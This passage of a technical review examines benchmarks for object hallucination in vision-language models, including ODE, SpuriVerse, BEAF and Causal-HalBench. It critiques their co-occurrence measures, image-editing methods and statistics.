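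A more likely explanation is that the absent objects are easier to reject in some bands than in others. Common objects each have many others that often appear with them, so choosing absent objects by co-occurrence always yields one that the model is likely to report by mistake. In a Random pair, both objects may be so uncommon that the model is unlikely to make this mistake even with the objects that appear with them most often.

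Long-tail pairs could be hardest for a related reason. An object with fifty links appears in fifty linked pairs, so the Long-tail rule is more likely to pick well-connected objects than a rule that ignores links. It also leaves out the objects most often seen with them. For example, if an image shows a dog with a piano instead of a frisbee, the model can be asked about the absent frisbee and may wrongly say it is there.

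Solving the two equations for each model gives a partial check. In this table, the first number is the false-yes rate and the second is the share of present objects that the model confirmed, both in percent.

| False yes / correct yes | Standard | Long-tail | Random | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 52 / 98 | 51 / 93 | 42 / 83 | 42 / 84 |
| InstructBLIP | 48 / 97 | 70 / 94 | 45 / 85 | 44 / 86 |
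| LLaVA-1.5 | 45 / 98 | 67 / 88 | 30 / 85 | 33 / 83 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35 / 96 | 41 / 90 | 17 / 82 | 23 / 78 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 34 / 95 | 36 / 83 | 19 / 83 | 21 / 77 |

All five models wrongly said yes less often on Random and Fictional pairs than on Standard ones, as the explanation predicts. Free descriptions show a similar pattern. ODE's Cog score is the share of mentioned objects that are on its list of absent objects that models are likely to mention. For LLaVA-1.5, it was 8.6% on Standard pairs and 11.2% on Long-tail ones, but under 5% on Random and Fictional pairs. Nobody had asked the model about these objects, so it seems to have been less prone to add the listed ones in those two bands. Seven of the eight models scored lower on both Random and Fictional pairs than on Standard ones. The exception is InternVL-2.5, whose four description scores for Standard pairs are identical to Qwen2-VL's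 for Random pairs, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Other studies confirm that the choice of absent objects can change a score considerably even with the same images. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, asked about six present and six absent objects in each of 2,000 photographs. LLaVA-NeXT's false-yes rate, as calculated from its precision and recall, was about 17% when they chose the absent objects by co-occurrence. It was about 24% when they chose objects whose names a text encoder rated as similar to those of present objects, which is a rough guide to visual similarity. The HalluScope benchmark, from *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), pairs each image with two absent objects, one chosen at random and one chosen for its association with the scene. Models did well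 on the random objects but worse on the associated ones.

The models also confirmed a smaller share of the present objects on Random pairs, which easier absent objects can't explain. For LLaVA-1.5, this share fell from 98% on Standard pairs to 85% on Random ones. The models may recognize objects less well in unusual pairs. Or FLUX may have left out or garbled more of the requested objects in those pairs, and the detector may have failed to filter out some of the faulty images. LLaVA-1.5 said yes less often on Random pairs, but it told present from absent objects about equally well in both bands. The gap between its yes rates for the two was 53 points on Standard pairs and 54 on Random ones.

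The order of the bands also differs between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, which used images from Stable Diffusion, four of the five models had their highest existence F1 on Long-tail pairs, the band where every model does worst in the final version.

### Attributes

The decline that Tu and colleagues describe appears in some of their attribute results, but their summary of these results is unreliable in the row for Standard pairs. LLaVA-1.5's scores in that row imply that 21% of the questions had the answer "no", while CogVLM's imply 42%, though both models should have received the same questions. The recall in that row also matches the recall for questions about states alone, such as colour and shape, so the row probably mixes different sets of questions.

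The results are more consistent when separated by type of attribute. On questions about states, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score was 78.6 for Standard pairs, 72.5 for Long-tail, 64.9 for Random and 62.9 for Fictional. CogVLM fell from 67.8 on Standard pairs to 42.0 on Fictional ones, and InstructBLIP fell from 64.4 to 55.8. MiniGPT-4 scored between 19.5 and 25.0 on all four types of pair.

LLaVA-1.5's decline looks real, at least for these images. Half of the state questions in each band had the answer no, so the mix of questions did not change. The model wrongly accepted 28% of false states for Standard pairs and 51% for Fictional ones, while the share of true states it accepted rose slightly, from 89% to 93%. If FLUX had drawn more objects in the wrong state, that share should have fallen. But the objects and their states also differ between bands, and some states are harder to judge than others.

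### Why free descriptions score so badly

For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the answer key, rises from about 8% on AMBER's photographs to 38.9% on ODE's Standard pairs. This is surprising because a picture of a dog with a frisbee should be easy to describe.

One possible cause is that the answer key omits objects visible in the image, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. Suppose an image shows a dog leaping for a frisbee on the grass, with a tree and a person behind it, and the model correctly describes all five. If the key lists only the dog, the frisbee and the grass, the tree and the person count as hallucinations, and CHAIR is 2/5, or 40%.

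AMBER's answer key is unusually complete. For *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had several groups of annotators list all visible objects, including background such as carpets and floors, and then corrected the lists by hand. For ODE, Tu and colleagues report running a detector on each image and recording the objects it found as the ground truth. ODE's key should therefore contain more than the two requested objects, which weakens the inference, but it will still lack anything the detector did not search for or did not find.

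The scores suggest that ODE's key is short. Both benchmarks also report Cover, the share of objects in the key that the description mentions. For LLaVA-1.5 it is about 51% on AMBER and 77.7% on Standard pairs. If the model mentions four objects per image, about 3.7 of them are in AMBER's key, which implies a key of about seven objects. On Standard pairs about 2.4 are in the key, which implies a key of about three. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and generated images of two objects may be plainer than photographs, but three is few for a picture that also has a ground, a background and anything else FLUX added.

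The kinds of objects counted as errors also fit the explanation. Objects on the list of tempting absent objects made up more than half of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated mentions on AMBER (4.2 of 7.8 points in Wang, Wang and colleagues' own results), but only 8.6 of 38.9 points on Standard pairs. Most of the increase came from objects that are neither in the key nor on that list, which would be expected if the model were naming ordinary things that the key lacks.

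Some of the increase may be real. On yes/no questions, which depend less on a complete answer key, LLaVA-1.5's false-yes rate rose by about half rather than fivefold, from 29% on AMBER to 45% on Standard pairs, though the two sets of questions covered different absent objects. Distortions in the generated images could also contribute, although MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP answered yes/no questions about ODE's images only slightly worse than questions about recent internet photographs. Having people list every visible object in a hundred of the images would show how much of the 38.9% is hallucination.

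### Training on the errors

Tu and colleagues also used ODE's images for training. They collected those on which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated, trained the model further on 800 samples from each band, and tested it on AMBER.

| LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existence questions: recall | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| Existence questions: F1 | 83.0 | 97.9 |
| Attribute questions: recall | 50.7 | 90.7 |
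| Attribute questions: F1 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Descriptions: CHAIR | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 36.1 | 28.5 |
| Descriptions: Cover | 51.4 | 50.4 |

The correct answer to every existence question is "no", so training that only taught the model to say "no" more often would produce the same large gain on these questions.

The attribute scores suggest that this is largely what happened. Recall rose by 40 points but F1 by only 3, so precision must have dropped, from about 90% to about 54%. The correct answer is yes for half of AMBER's attribute questions, and the drop in precision implies that the share of these the model answered correctly fell from about 94% to about 24%. Its accuracy on all attribute questions would then have fallen from 72% to 57%, not far above guessing.

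The improvement in descriptions is better evidence, because a model cannot avoid errors there by answering "no". The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 7.6 points, while the descriptions covered almost as many real objects as before. However, it is unclear whether ODE's choice of pairs contributed to this improvement, because there was no second model trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. Standard pairs helped most and Long-tail pairs helped less than Random ones, so rare combinations do not seem to have caused the improvement.

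### Asking about the same object in different company

ODE's bands differ in which objects they contain as well as in how often those objects appear together. A Standard pair might be a dog and a frisbee, while a Fictional pair might be a whale and a toaster. If a model does worse on the whale and toaster image, the cause may be the unusual combination, or the model may recognize toasters poorly regardless of what else is in the image.

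Swapping objects between common pairs would remove this problem. For example, dog with frisbee and fork with plate could become dog with plate and fork with frisbee. The original and swapped pairs would then contain the same four objects equally often. Asking about the same absent object in every image would also keep the questions constant, as in the four-cell design.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Causal-HalBench* by editing photographs. They marked one object in each of 757 COCO photographs and had FLUX replace it with something that rarely appears with another object in the scene, which produced 1,387 edited photographs. Before and after each edit, they asked models whether the photograph showed absent objects that often accompany the original one. If the original object had been causing false yeses, accuracy should rise once it is gone.

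Accuracy rose for all nine models, but by very different amounts. Kimi-VL improved from 75.2% to 85.4%, InternVL2.5 from 72.4% to 79.5% and GPT-4o from 91.0% to 92.5%. For four of the nine, the gain was half a percentage point or less. With 2,774 questions on each side of the comparison, gains that small could easily be due to chance.

The edits also made models less likely to confirm an object that was still in the picture. Accuracy on these objects fell by between 1.8 points (Qwen2.5-VL) and 8.1 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). As in the invented keyboard example, models were more likely to answer yes about an object when the picture also contained something it often appears with, whether or not yes was correct.

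This is better evidence for co-occurrence than ODE's bands provide, because the question and most of the picture stay the same. But the edit may damage neighbouring objects, which would also reduce correct "yes" answers. The replaced object may have looked like the absent one, in which case the edit removed a look-alike as well as an object that usually appears with it. And because the new object is unusual in the scene, the comparison mixes the effect of removing a familiar object with the effect of adding an unusual one.

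*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the scene and the queried object fixed, and it uses generated images. But it varies the wording of the question rather than the companion object.

### Counting what a model has seen

ODE's link weights are meant to reflect associations that a model learned in training. But the training data is far larger than AMBER and mostly different from it, so two objects that never appear together in AMBER may have appeared together thousands of times in training.

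Raw counts also confuse association with popularity. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images contain a person, 200 a chair and 100 both. This is exactly the overlap one would expect by chance. If 20 images contain a keyboard, 20 a mouse and 15 both, the count is much lower but the association far stronger. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

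Using natural logarithms, the pointwise mutual information is log(0.1 / (0.5 × 0.2)) = 0 for the person and the chair, and log(0.015 / (0.02 × 0.02)) = 3.6 for the keyboard and the mouse. Ranking by raw count would make the person and the chair the more "standard" pair.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* uses PMI calculated from real training data, the captions of the 400 million images in LAION-400M. In it, Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie selected 200,000 pairs from across the whole range of PMI, each consisting of an object to be recognized and a companion, and used FLUX to generate an image of each pair. They tested a version of CLIP trained on the same captions. It named the object correctly 14 percentage points more often in the top 5% of pairs by PMI than in the bottom 5%.

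Qu and Xie acknowledge that FLUX may draw rare pairs badly, which would produce the same gap. They therefore also pasted small generated pictures of companions into real photographs, where the object to be recognized was certain to be present, though the pasted picture occasionally covered it. The gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points, so faulty generation cannot be the whole explanation.

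The two tests seem to measure partly different things, though. Further training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on such photographs from 10 points to 1 but barely changed the correlation on the generated images.

Qu and Xie found similar correlations when LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, answered questions about ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 15 points higher at the top of the PMI range than at the bottom on two sets of open-ended questions, and 4 points higher on yes/no questions. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the questions at the two ends may differ in difficulty. Qu and Xie also linked PMI to LLaVA's tendency to say yes, but they measured this on questions whose correct answer was yes. The result is consistent with a bias toward yes but does not directly show that LLaVA wrongly answers yes more often at higher PMI.

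Captions are also an imperfect record of images. People rarely mention the floor, and a picture captioned "my new keyboard" may well include a mouse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, avoided counting co-occurrences by testing models on 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which developers commonly use to train such models. They covered one object in each photograph with a black patch and asked the models whether that object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no in 49% of cases, the smallest Qwen2-VL model in 94% and the largest in 64%. When captioning a picture with a remote control, a model gave higher internal scores to absent objects that often accompany remotes, such as a television or a laptop, than to other absent objects. The patch test links errors to pictures that the models had probably seen, but it leaves the rest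 of the scene intact, so it cannot show which accompanying object prompted a false yes.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, but public captions may be a usable substitute. When Qu and Xie tested a LLaVA model built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, the LAION counts predicted its accuracy about as well as they did for the model trained on LAION. Researchers could therefore re-sort ODE's existing 808 images by PMI in LAION and check whether the order of the four bands stays the same.

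## Comparing images with and without one feature

To test whether a feature led a model to a particular wrong answer, researchers can compare similar images with and without that feature. This test is more direct than studying co-occurrence, which rarely shows which feature led to the error.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a collection of such tests from generated images. One example shows a person holding an umbrella in visible sunlight. A model asked to name the weather may say it is rainy, because umbrellas usually accompany rain. If the umbrella causes the error, the same model should recognize sunny weather more often in similar scenes without one.

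### From 55,911 questions to 124 cases

To find features that might mislead a model, Yang and colleagues started from errors that GPT-4o had made on four existing sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, and narrowed these down in steps.

| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Questions given to GPT-4o | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious feature | 1,717 |
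| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| Models did worse on generated images with the feature | 124 |

GPT-4o's explanations of its own errors are weak evidence, because the prompt stated that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation and asked for two candidate features. Two team members reviewed the cases much more strictly, accepting only 11% of those that reached them and correcting the proposed feature where necessary.

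For each of the 194 remaining cases, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence descriptions of a scene, with the same correct answer for both. For the umbrella, these might be "a man walks through a sunlit park" and "a man with an umbrella walks through a sunlit park". Stable Diffusion then made ten images from each description, 3,880 in all, at a cost of about $310. People checked that the images matched the descriptions and rewrote descriptions that had produced unsuitable images.

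Finally, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the original question about all twenty images. Yang and colleagues kept case *i* if at least one of the three models *f* was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature:

$$\max_{f}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(f, G_i^{\text{without}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(f, G_i^{\text{with}})\right] \geq 0.30$$

With ten images in each group *G*, this means at least three more right answers in one group than in the other. If Gemini recognizes the sunshine in nine of the ten park images without an umbrella and in five of the ten with one, the gap is 0.4 and the case stays in, even if the umbrella has no effect on the other two models.

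This gap is a version of the context effect that uses accuracy instead of the share of yes answers. However, all twenty images show sunny weather, so the test lacks the other half of the four-cell design, rainy scenes with and without umbrellas.

Some features in the collection don't usually accompany the wrong answer. In 37% of the 124 cases, the model responds to the most eye-catching part of the image instead of the part the question is about, and 33% involve objects that often appear together. A smaller group involves resemblance, such as when a model mistakes a mannequin for a person. Removing the mannequin would probably prevent that error, but poor perception could cause it as easily as a learned association could.

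### Scores on SpuriVerse

For each case, the finished benchmark contains the original photograph and the ten generated images with the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on both kinds of image, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
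|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random choice | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's score on the original photographs is of little use for comparing it with other models, because the photographs were selected on the basis that GPT-4o got them wrong. If it had repeated its earlier answers, it would have scored zero. It got 19 of the 124 right only because its answers vary between runs. On the generated images, which Yang and colleagues made afterwards, it ranks third of the 15 models.

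The same selection also lowers the other models' scores, though by less, because a question that misleads GPT-4o is likely to mislead similar models. This helps explain why all 15 did worse than random choice on the photographs, since random guessing doesn't favor the misleading answer.

The generated images avoid part of this problem, but the table compares results on images with the feature to results on ordinary questions, which are about other pictures and may be easier. A fair comparison would use the ten generated images without the feature, but Yang and colleagues used those to select cases and left them out of the main results. The gap of 30 to 50 points between the last two columns therefore does not measure the effect of the spurious features.

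### How often a feature could pass by chance

Ten images per group is a small sample, and a gap of three right answers can arise even if the feature has no effect. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 0.5 with and without the umbrella. Let *X* be its number of right answers on the ten images without it and *Y* the number on the ten with it. The condition *X* − *Y* ≥ 3 is the same as *X* + (10 − *Y*) ≥ 13, and the left side behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin:

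$$P(X - Y \geq 3) = P(\mathrm{Bin}(20,\, 0.5) \geq 13) \approx 0.13$$

The rule gives three models a chance to produce such a gap. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^3 \approx 0.35$$

A feature with no effect would thus have about a one in three chance of passing.

This figure depends on several assumptions. The chance is highest at an accuracy of 0.5, where answers vary most, and falls to about 3% for one model and 9% for three at an accuracy of 0.9. The three models also answer questions about the same twenty images, so a confusing image is likely to mislead more than one of them, which brings the combined chance closer to that for a single model. However, ten images generated from the same sentence tend to look alike, so an accidental quirk in one description could change many of the ten answers at once. Large gaps would then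 occur more often than with coin tosses.

The prior human review makes the problem less serious. An ineffective feature has a 35% chance of passing, but the share of ineffective features among the 124 that passed also depends on how many there were among the 194 candidates. Many of the candidates were probably genuine, because reviewers had already looked at a real photograph and a real error and judged that the feature explained the error.

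The numbers also give a rough upper limit on how many ineffective features reached the final benchmark. If all the effective features passed and ineffective ones passed 35% of the time, then for 124 of the 194 to pass, about 107 must have been ineffective. About 37 of those would have passed, making up 30% of the benchmark. If ineffective features passed only 13% of the time, about 11 of the 124 would be ineffective. Both estimates would be lower if some effective features failed the test, as some probably did with so few images.

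The review and the test were not fully separate, though, because the annotators' software could show them how models answered one image of each kind while they were still revising the descriptions. Testing the 124 cases on new images would resolve this concern, since most cases that had passed by luck would no longer show a gap. Twenty new images per case would cost about $200 at the same price per image.

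### Warnings and further training

Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on three models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little on the original photographs, except with GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 16% to 25%. In the other prompt, they warned that the image might contain spurious features and asked the model to describe them and then answer without relying on them. This prompt raised accuracy on the photographs from 16% to 42% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 50% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 38% to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two points in each case.

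Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, since the best result is only 11 points above random choice. The warning still helped a good deal and took very little effort to add. Some of the gains are uncertain, however, because Llama's accuracy on the generated images without any special prompt is 42.6% in the main results but 29.8% in this comparison, a larger difference than many of the improvements.

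Further training had a greater effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on about 70% of the cases, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested them on cases with features absent from the training cases. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five splits of the cases.

| Training material | Llama: new photographs | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: new photographs | Qwen: ordinary questions |
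|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original photographs | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on new photographs, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points and Llama's by 17. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and consider the whole scene, and that those shortcuts had previously helped them answer some ordinary questions correctly.

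In nearly every SpuriVerse question, the most tempting option is wrong, so a model could also improve by learning to reject the answer that first seems likely, whatever the picture shows. That habit would carry over to new features, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the likely answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced Qwen's loss to 7 points and left it with a gain of 30. This is a better trade-off, but it does not rule out that the model learned to reject likely answers. Training images in which the tempting answer is correct, such as people with umbrellas in the rain, would test this more directly.

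### Erasing an object from a photograph

Editing can remove one object from a photograph while leaving most of the scene unchanged. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ReactBench* to test whether models still report the removed object when the object it usually appears with remains. Their photographs come from Visual Genome, whose annotators recorded objects and the relations between them, such as "mustard on hot dog".

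To find strong associations, they counted the images *C* that contain each object and each pair, and calculated how often one object appears given the other:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{C(A \cap B)}{C(A)}$$

A pair of objects qualified if the two appeared together at least 50 times and the larger of *P(B | A)* and *P(A | B)* was at least 0.2. If 1,000 images contained a keyboard, 200 a mouse and 150 both, *P(mouse | keyboard)* would be 0.15 and *P(keyboard | mouse)* would be 0.75, so the pair would qualify. Using the larger value keeps pairs in which a rare object nearly always appears with a common one. But unlike pointwise mutual information, the rule does not correct for how common each object is, so almost any object could qualify when paired with a very common one.

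A multimodal model then wrote an instruction to remove one object and leave the rest unchanged, and the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 carried it out. Across the benchmark's three editing tasks, reviewers accepted only about 40% of the edited images. The erasure task has 1,595 images with twelve questions each.

Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct did best among the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, with 64.5% of answers correct. Qwen3.5-27B reached 48.0% and LLaVA-v1.6-7B reached 29.3%. Reasoning lowered Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy to 58.9% but raised LLaVA's to 43.8%.

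These averages combine very different questions. The table illustrates five of the twelve question types with one example from the benchmark, a hot dog with its line of mustard erased. It also gives Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct's error rate on each type across all the images.

| Question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Is there mustard on the hot dog? (two versions) | 14% and 18% |
| The same, after a remark that hot dogs usually have mustard | 10% |
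| What is the texture of the mustard? (free answer) | 62% |
| The same, with "there is no mustard" among four options | 14% |
| Is there mustard or a bicycle on the hot dog? (free answer) | 67% |

Every question is about the same picture, so the wording accounts for much of the model's 35.5% average error rate. When the question assumes there is mustard, the model usually answers as if there were, but it rarely does so if one of the options says there is none. Questions with a remark about usual toppings had the highest average accuracy, at 69%, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the remark to mislead models. The remark may be a clue that the question is a trick.

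The erasure task therefore tests co-occurrence and leading questions together. Like AMBER's existence questions, it favours models that tend to deny things. In the hot dog example, the right answer is "no" for all four yes/no questions and the last option for all four multiple-choice questions.

### Asking before and after

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, asked the same question about both versions of a photograph. They took the 500 COCO photographs used in POPE and removed one kind of object at a time, which gave them 1,727 edited photographs. For an object that has been removed, the answer should change from yes to no. BEAF's main score, called True Understanding, is the share of removed objects for which a model is right both times:

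$$\mathrm{TU} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{removed objects with a correct answer before and after}}{\text{all removed objects}}$$

In the remaining cases, the model says yes both times, says no both times, or is wrong both times. A separate score, Indecision, covers objects that the edit should not have affected. It is the share of questions about them for which the model's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the edit. All figures in this table are percentages.

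| Model | Right both times | Yes both times | No both times | Wrong both times | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra 7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 6.1 |

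LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74.9% of all the benchmark's questions correctly but detected fewer than one in four removals. Ordinary accuracy therefore hides most of this failure.

Removed objects were also much harder to reject than other absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 7B wrongly answered yes for 61% of removed objects, compared with about 25% of all absent objects in the benchmark, a rate calculated from its precision and recall. Removed objects may be harder because they were originally in the scene, so the rest of it still fits them. Removing them may also have left visible traces.

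He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the idea on a larger scale. Their benchmark, ROHE, has 5,504 pairs from COCO's 2017 validation set. They chose objects that appear only once in a photograph and removed them with LaMa, an inpainting program that fills a marked area to match its surroundings. They discarded cases in which people could still see part of the object. The acc score is the share of objects that a model identifies as present in the original. The acc+ score counts an object only if the model also identifies it as absent after the removal.

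LLaVA-1.5 7B confirmed 99.8% of the objects but passed both parts for only 39.2%, so it still reported about 61% of the objects it had confirmed after they were removed, about the same as in BEAF. Monkey-Chat had the highest acc+, at 68.2%, although it missed 14% of the objects in the originals. It correctly reported 79% of the objects it had confirmed as absent after their removal. LLaVA-1.5 7B did much better on some kinds of object than others, passing both parts for 75% of animals and 70% of people but only 17% of accessories and 13% of appliances. Removing a small accessory leaves most of the evidence for a typical scene intact, but small accessories are also harder to see.

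He and colleagues then used object removal to train LLaVA-1.5 7B. They trained it to assign a given answer a higher probability with the original photograph than with a version that lacked the object most mentioned in the conversation. Its acc+ rose from 39.2% to 61.7%, whereas ordinary preference training on the same data left it at 38.9%. The model also improved on unedited photographs, which suggests that it didn't just learn to recognize traces of LaMa's editing. On AMBER, the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.6% to 25.1%, and the descriptions covered slightly more of the real objects.

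### Changing the companion instead

Measuring how a keyboard affects a model's answers about a mouse requires changing the keyboard and still asking about the mouse. Removing the mouse from the desk does not measure this effect, because the keyboard is in both pictures.

Causal-HalBench, the set of edited COCO photographs in which an unusual object replaces a familiar one, does this. Xu and colleagues define the average causal effect of the edit as

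$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[Y \mid do(X = X_{cf}),\, Q] - E[Y \mid X,\, Q]$$

*X* is the original photograph, *X<sub>cf</sub>* is the edited one and *Q* is the question. *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each expectation *E* is an accuracy. The *do* notation comes from causal inference and marks a variable that an experimenter sets rather than observes.

For an absent object *Q<sub>a</sub>* and for an object *Q<sub>c</sub>* that remains in the picture, Xu and colleagues calculate

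$$\mathrm{AAC} = \mathrm{Acc}(X_{cf}, Q_a) - \mathrm{Acc}(X, Q_a) \qquad \mathrm{CAC} = \mathrm{Acc}(X, Q_c) - \mathrm{Acc}(X_{cf}, Q_c)$$

AAC is the ACE for absent objects. CAC has the opposite sign from the ACE, so AAC and CAC are both positive when a model relies on the replaced companion. Accuracy on an absent object is one minus the false-yes rate, so AAC is also the context effect.

A third measure is the share of inserted unusual objects that a model fails to confirm. It was 27.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.3% for InternVL2.5-8B, compared with 6.8% for the older LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations. But Qwen2.5-VL also failed to confirm 30.0% of the ordinary objects in the original photographs, so it seems to answer "no" too often in general. Six of the nine models missed unusual objects less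 often than ordinary ones. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception, missing 29.3% of the unusual objects and 11.1% of the ordinary ones. The third measure alone does not show that unfamiliarity makes models miss objects, but it cannot rule this out either, because the inserted objects may be larger or easier to see.

BEAF's Indecision score is a rough measure of how much the presence of one object affects answers about others, on average. Removing one kind of object changed the correctness of only 5% to 7% of answers about other objects. But most pairs of objects in a photograph are not strongly associated, so the average can hide large effects in particular scenes. In one photograph, removing either a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's mistakes about other objects.

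### What an edit leaves behind

The causal formula attributes the whole change in accuracy to the edit, but an edit may change more than intended. Moon and colleagues found leftover shadows, blurred afterimages and fragments such as a cat's tail, from which a person or a model could infer what had been removed. They had annotators repair these images by hand. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting only approximates a true intervention and may damage neighbouring objects.

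Traces of an edit can raise or lower a model's false-yes rate. A leftover shadow can make the model report the missing mouse, while an unnaturally smooth patch might act as a cue that something was removed and make a "no" answer more likely.

Traces can remain even when people approve the image. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 pairs of images by removing one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from a copy of each original. Three annotators, who did not know which images were edited, gave the right answer for 98% of the edits. Nine models released in 2026 and tested that October answered that the part was not visible in 40% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the edits, although they were right about 94% to 100% of the originals. So the difficulty with removals seen in models from 2023 to 2025 persists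 in these newer ones.

The wording of the question does not seem to be the main cause. Luo and colleagues also asked five models to list every visible part, without naming the missing one. When the results were adjusted for parts that the models leave out anyway, they were within 8 points of those from the direct question, and the models ranked in the same order.

Luo and colleagues then examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A simple classifier trained on that activity distinguished edited from original images with a score of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer of the language model onwards, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's own answers identified the missing part in only 29% of the edits. The classifier may have detected the editing rather than the absence, so this gap does not establish that the model's internal activity encodes the absence but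 its answers omit it. A classifier that used only an area far from the missing part did as well as one that used the area of the part itself (0.734 against 0.727). The editing program had redrawn 64% of the images, and most edited images also differed from their originals in resolution.

Automatic checks don't help much with such edits. Grounding DINO, the detector used to filter STRANGE-Bench, reported the part in 90.0% of the originals and in 89.2% of the images from which it was missing. The best of three detectors scored 0.64 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. People have to inspect the images, at least when the edit removes part of a larger object.

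Li and colleagues put black patches over objects in COCO training photographs. This hides each object completely and leaves no shadows inside the covered area, but it makes the alteration obvious, and a model may treat a hidden object differently from an absent one.

### Separate images or edited photographs

Edited photographs usually provide better control than separately generated images. When Stable Diffusion draws one park with an umbrella and another without, the people, trees, light and camera angle can all change too. Some of these differences are random and average out over many images, but others come from the generator's associations. For example, a prompt with an umbrella may produce darker clouds, which make the sunshine harder to recognize. Generating more images would not remove that difference, so a model that did worse on the umbrella images would be responding partly to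 the weather.

Editing also requires fewer images, because each photograph is compared with its own edited version. Suppose a model's false-yes rate is about 25% in both conditions and an edit changes 6% of its answers, roughly as in BEAF. The margin of error for the difference is then about ±5 percentage points with 100 pairs, compared with about ±12 with 100 separate images in each condition.

Editing restricts the choice of scenes, because the photograph must already exist and the object must be one that an editor can remove cleanly. The edited images that pass review probably contain more small objects on plain backgrounds than photographs do in general. Generated images avoid these limits, and they contain no shadows or fragments left by a removed object.

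ReactBench raises a different objection, that wholly generated images may not represent the real world. This is a serious concern when estimating how often a model goes wrong in everyday use, but less so when testing whether an umbrella can mislead a model at all, since an artificial scene can show that as long as the sunshine is clear. SpuriVerse provides some evidence on both sides. All 15 models scored higher on its generated images than on the original photographs, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to simpler scenes, though choosing the photographs from GPT-4o's errors also contributes. Yet training on the generated images improved accuracy on new photographs about as much as on new generated ones, so what the models learned was not specific to how generated images look.

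The objection also applies to ReactBench itself, though less strongly. Its images start as photographs, but a generative editor produces the final versions, and such editors may redraw more than the intended area. LaMa leaves everything outside the marked area unchanged.

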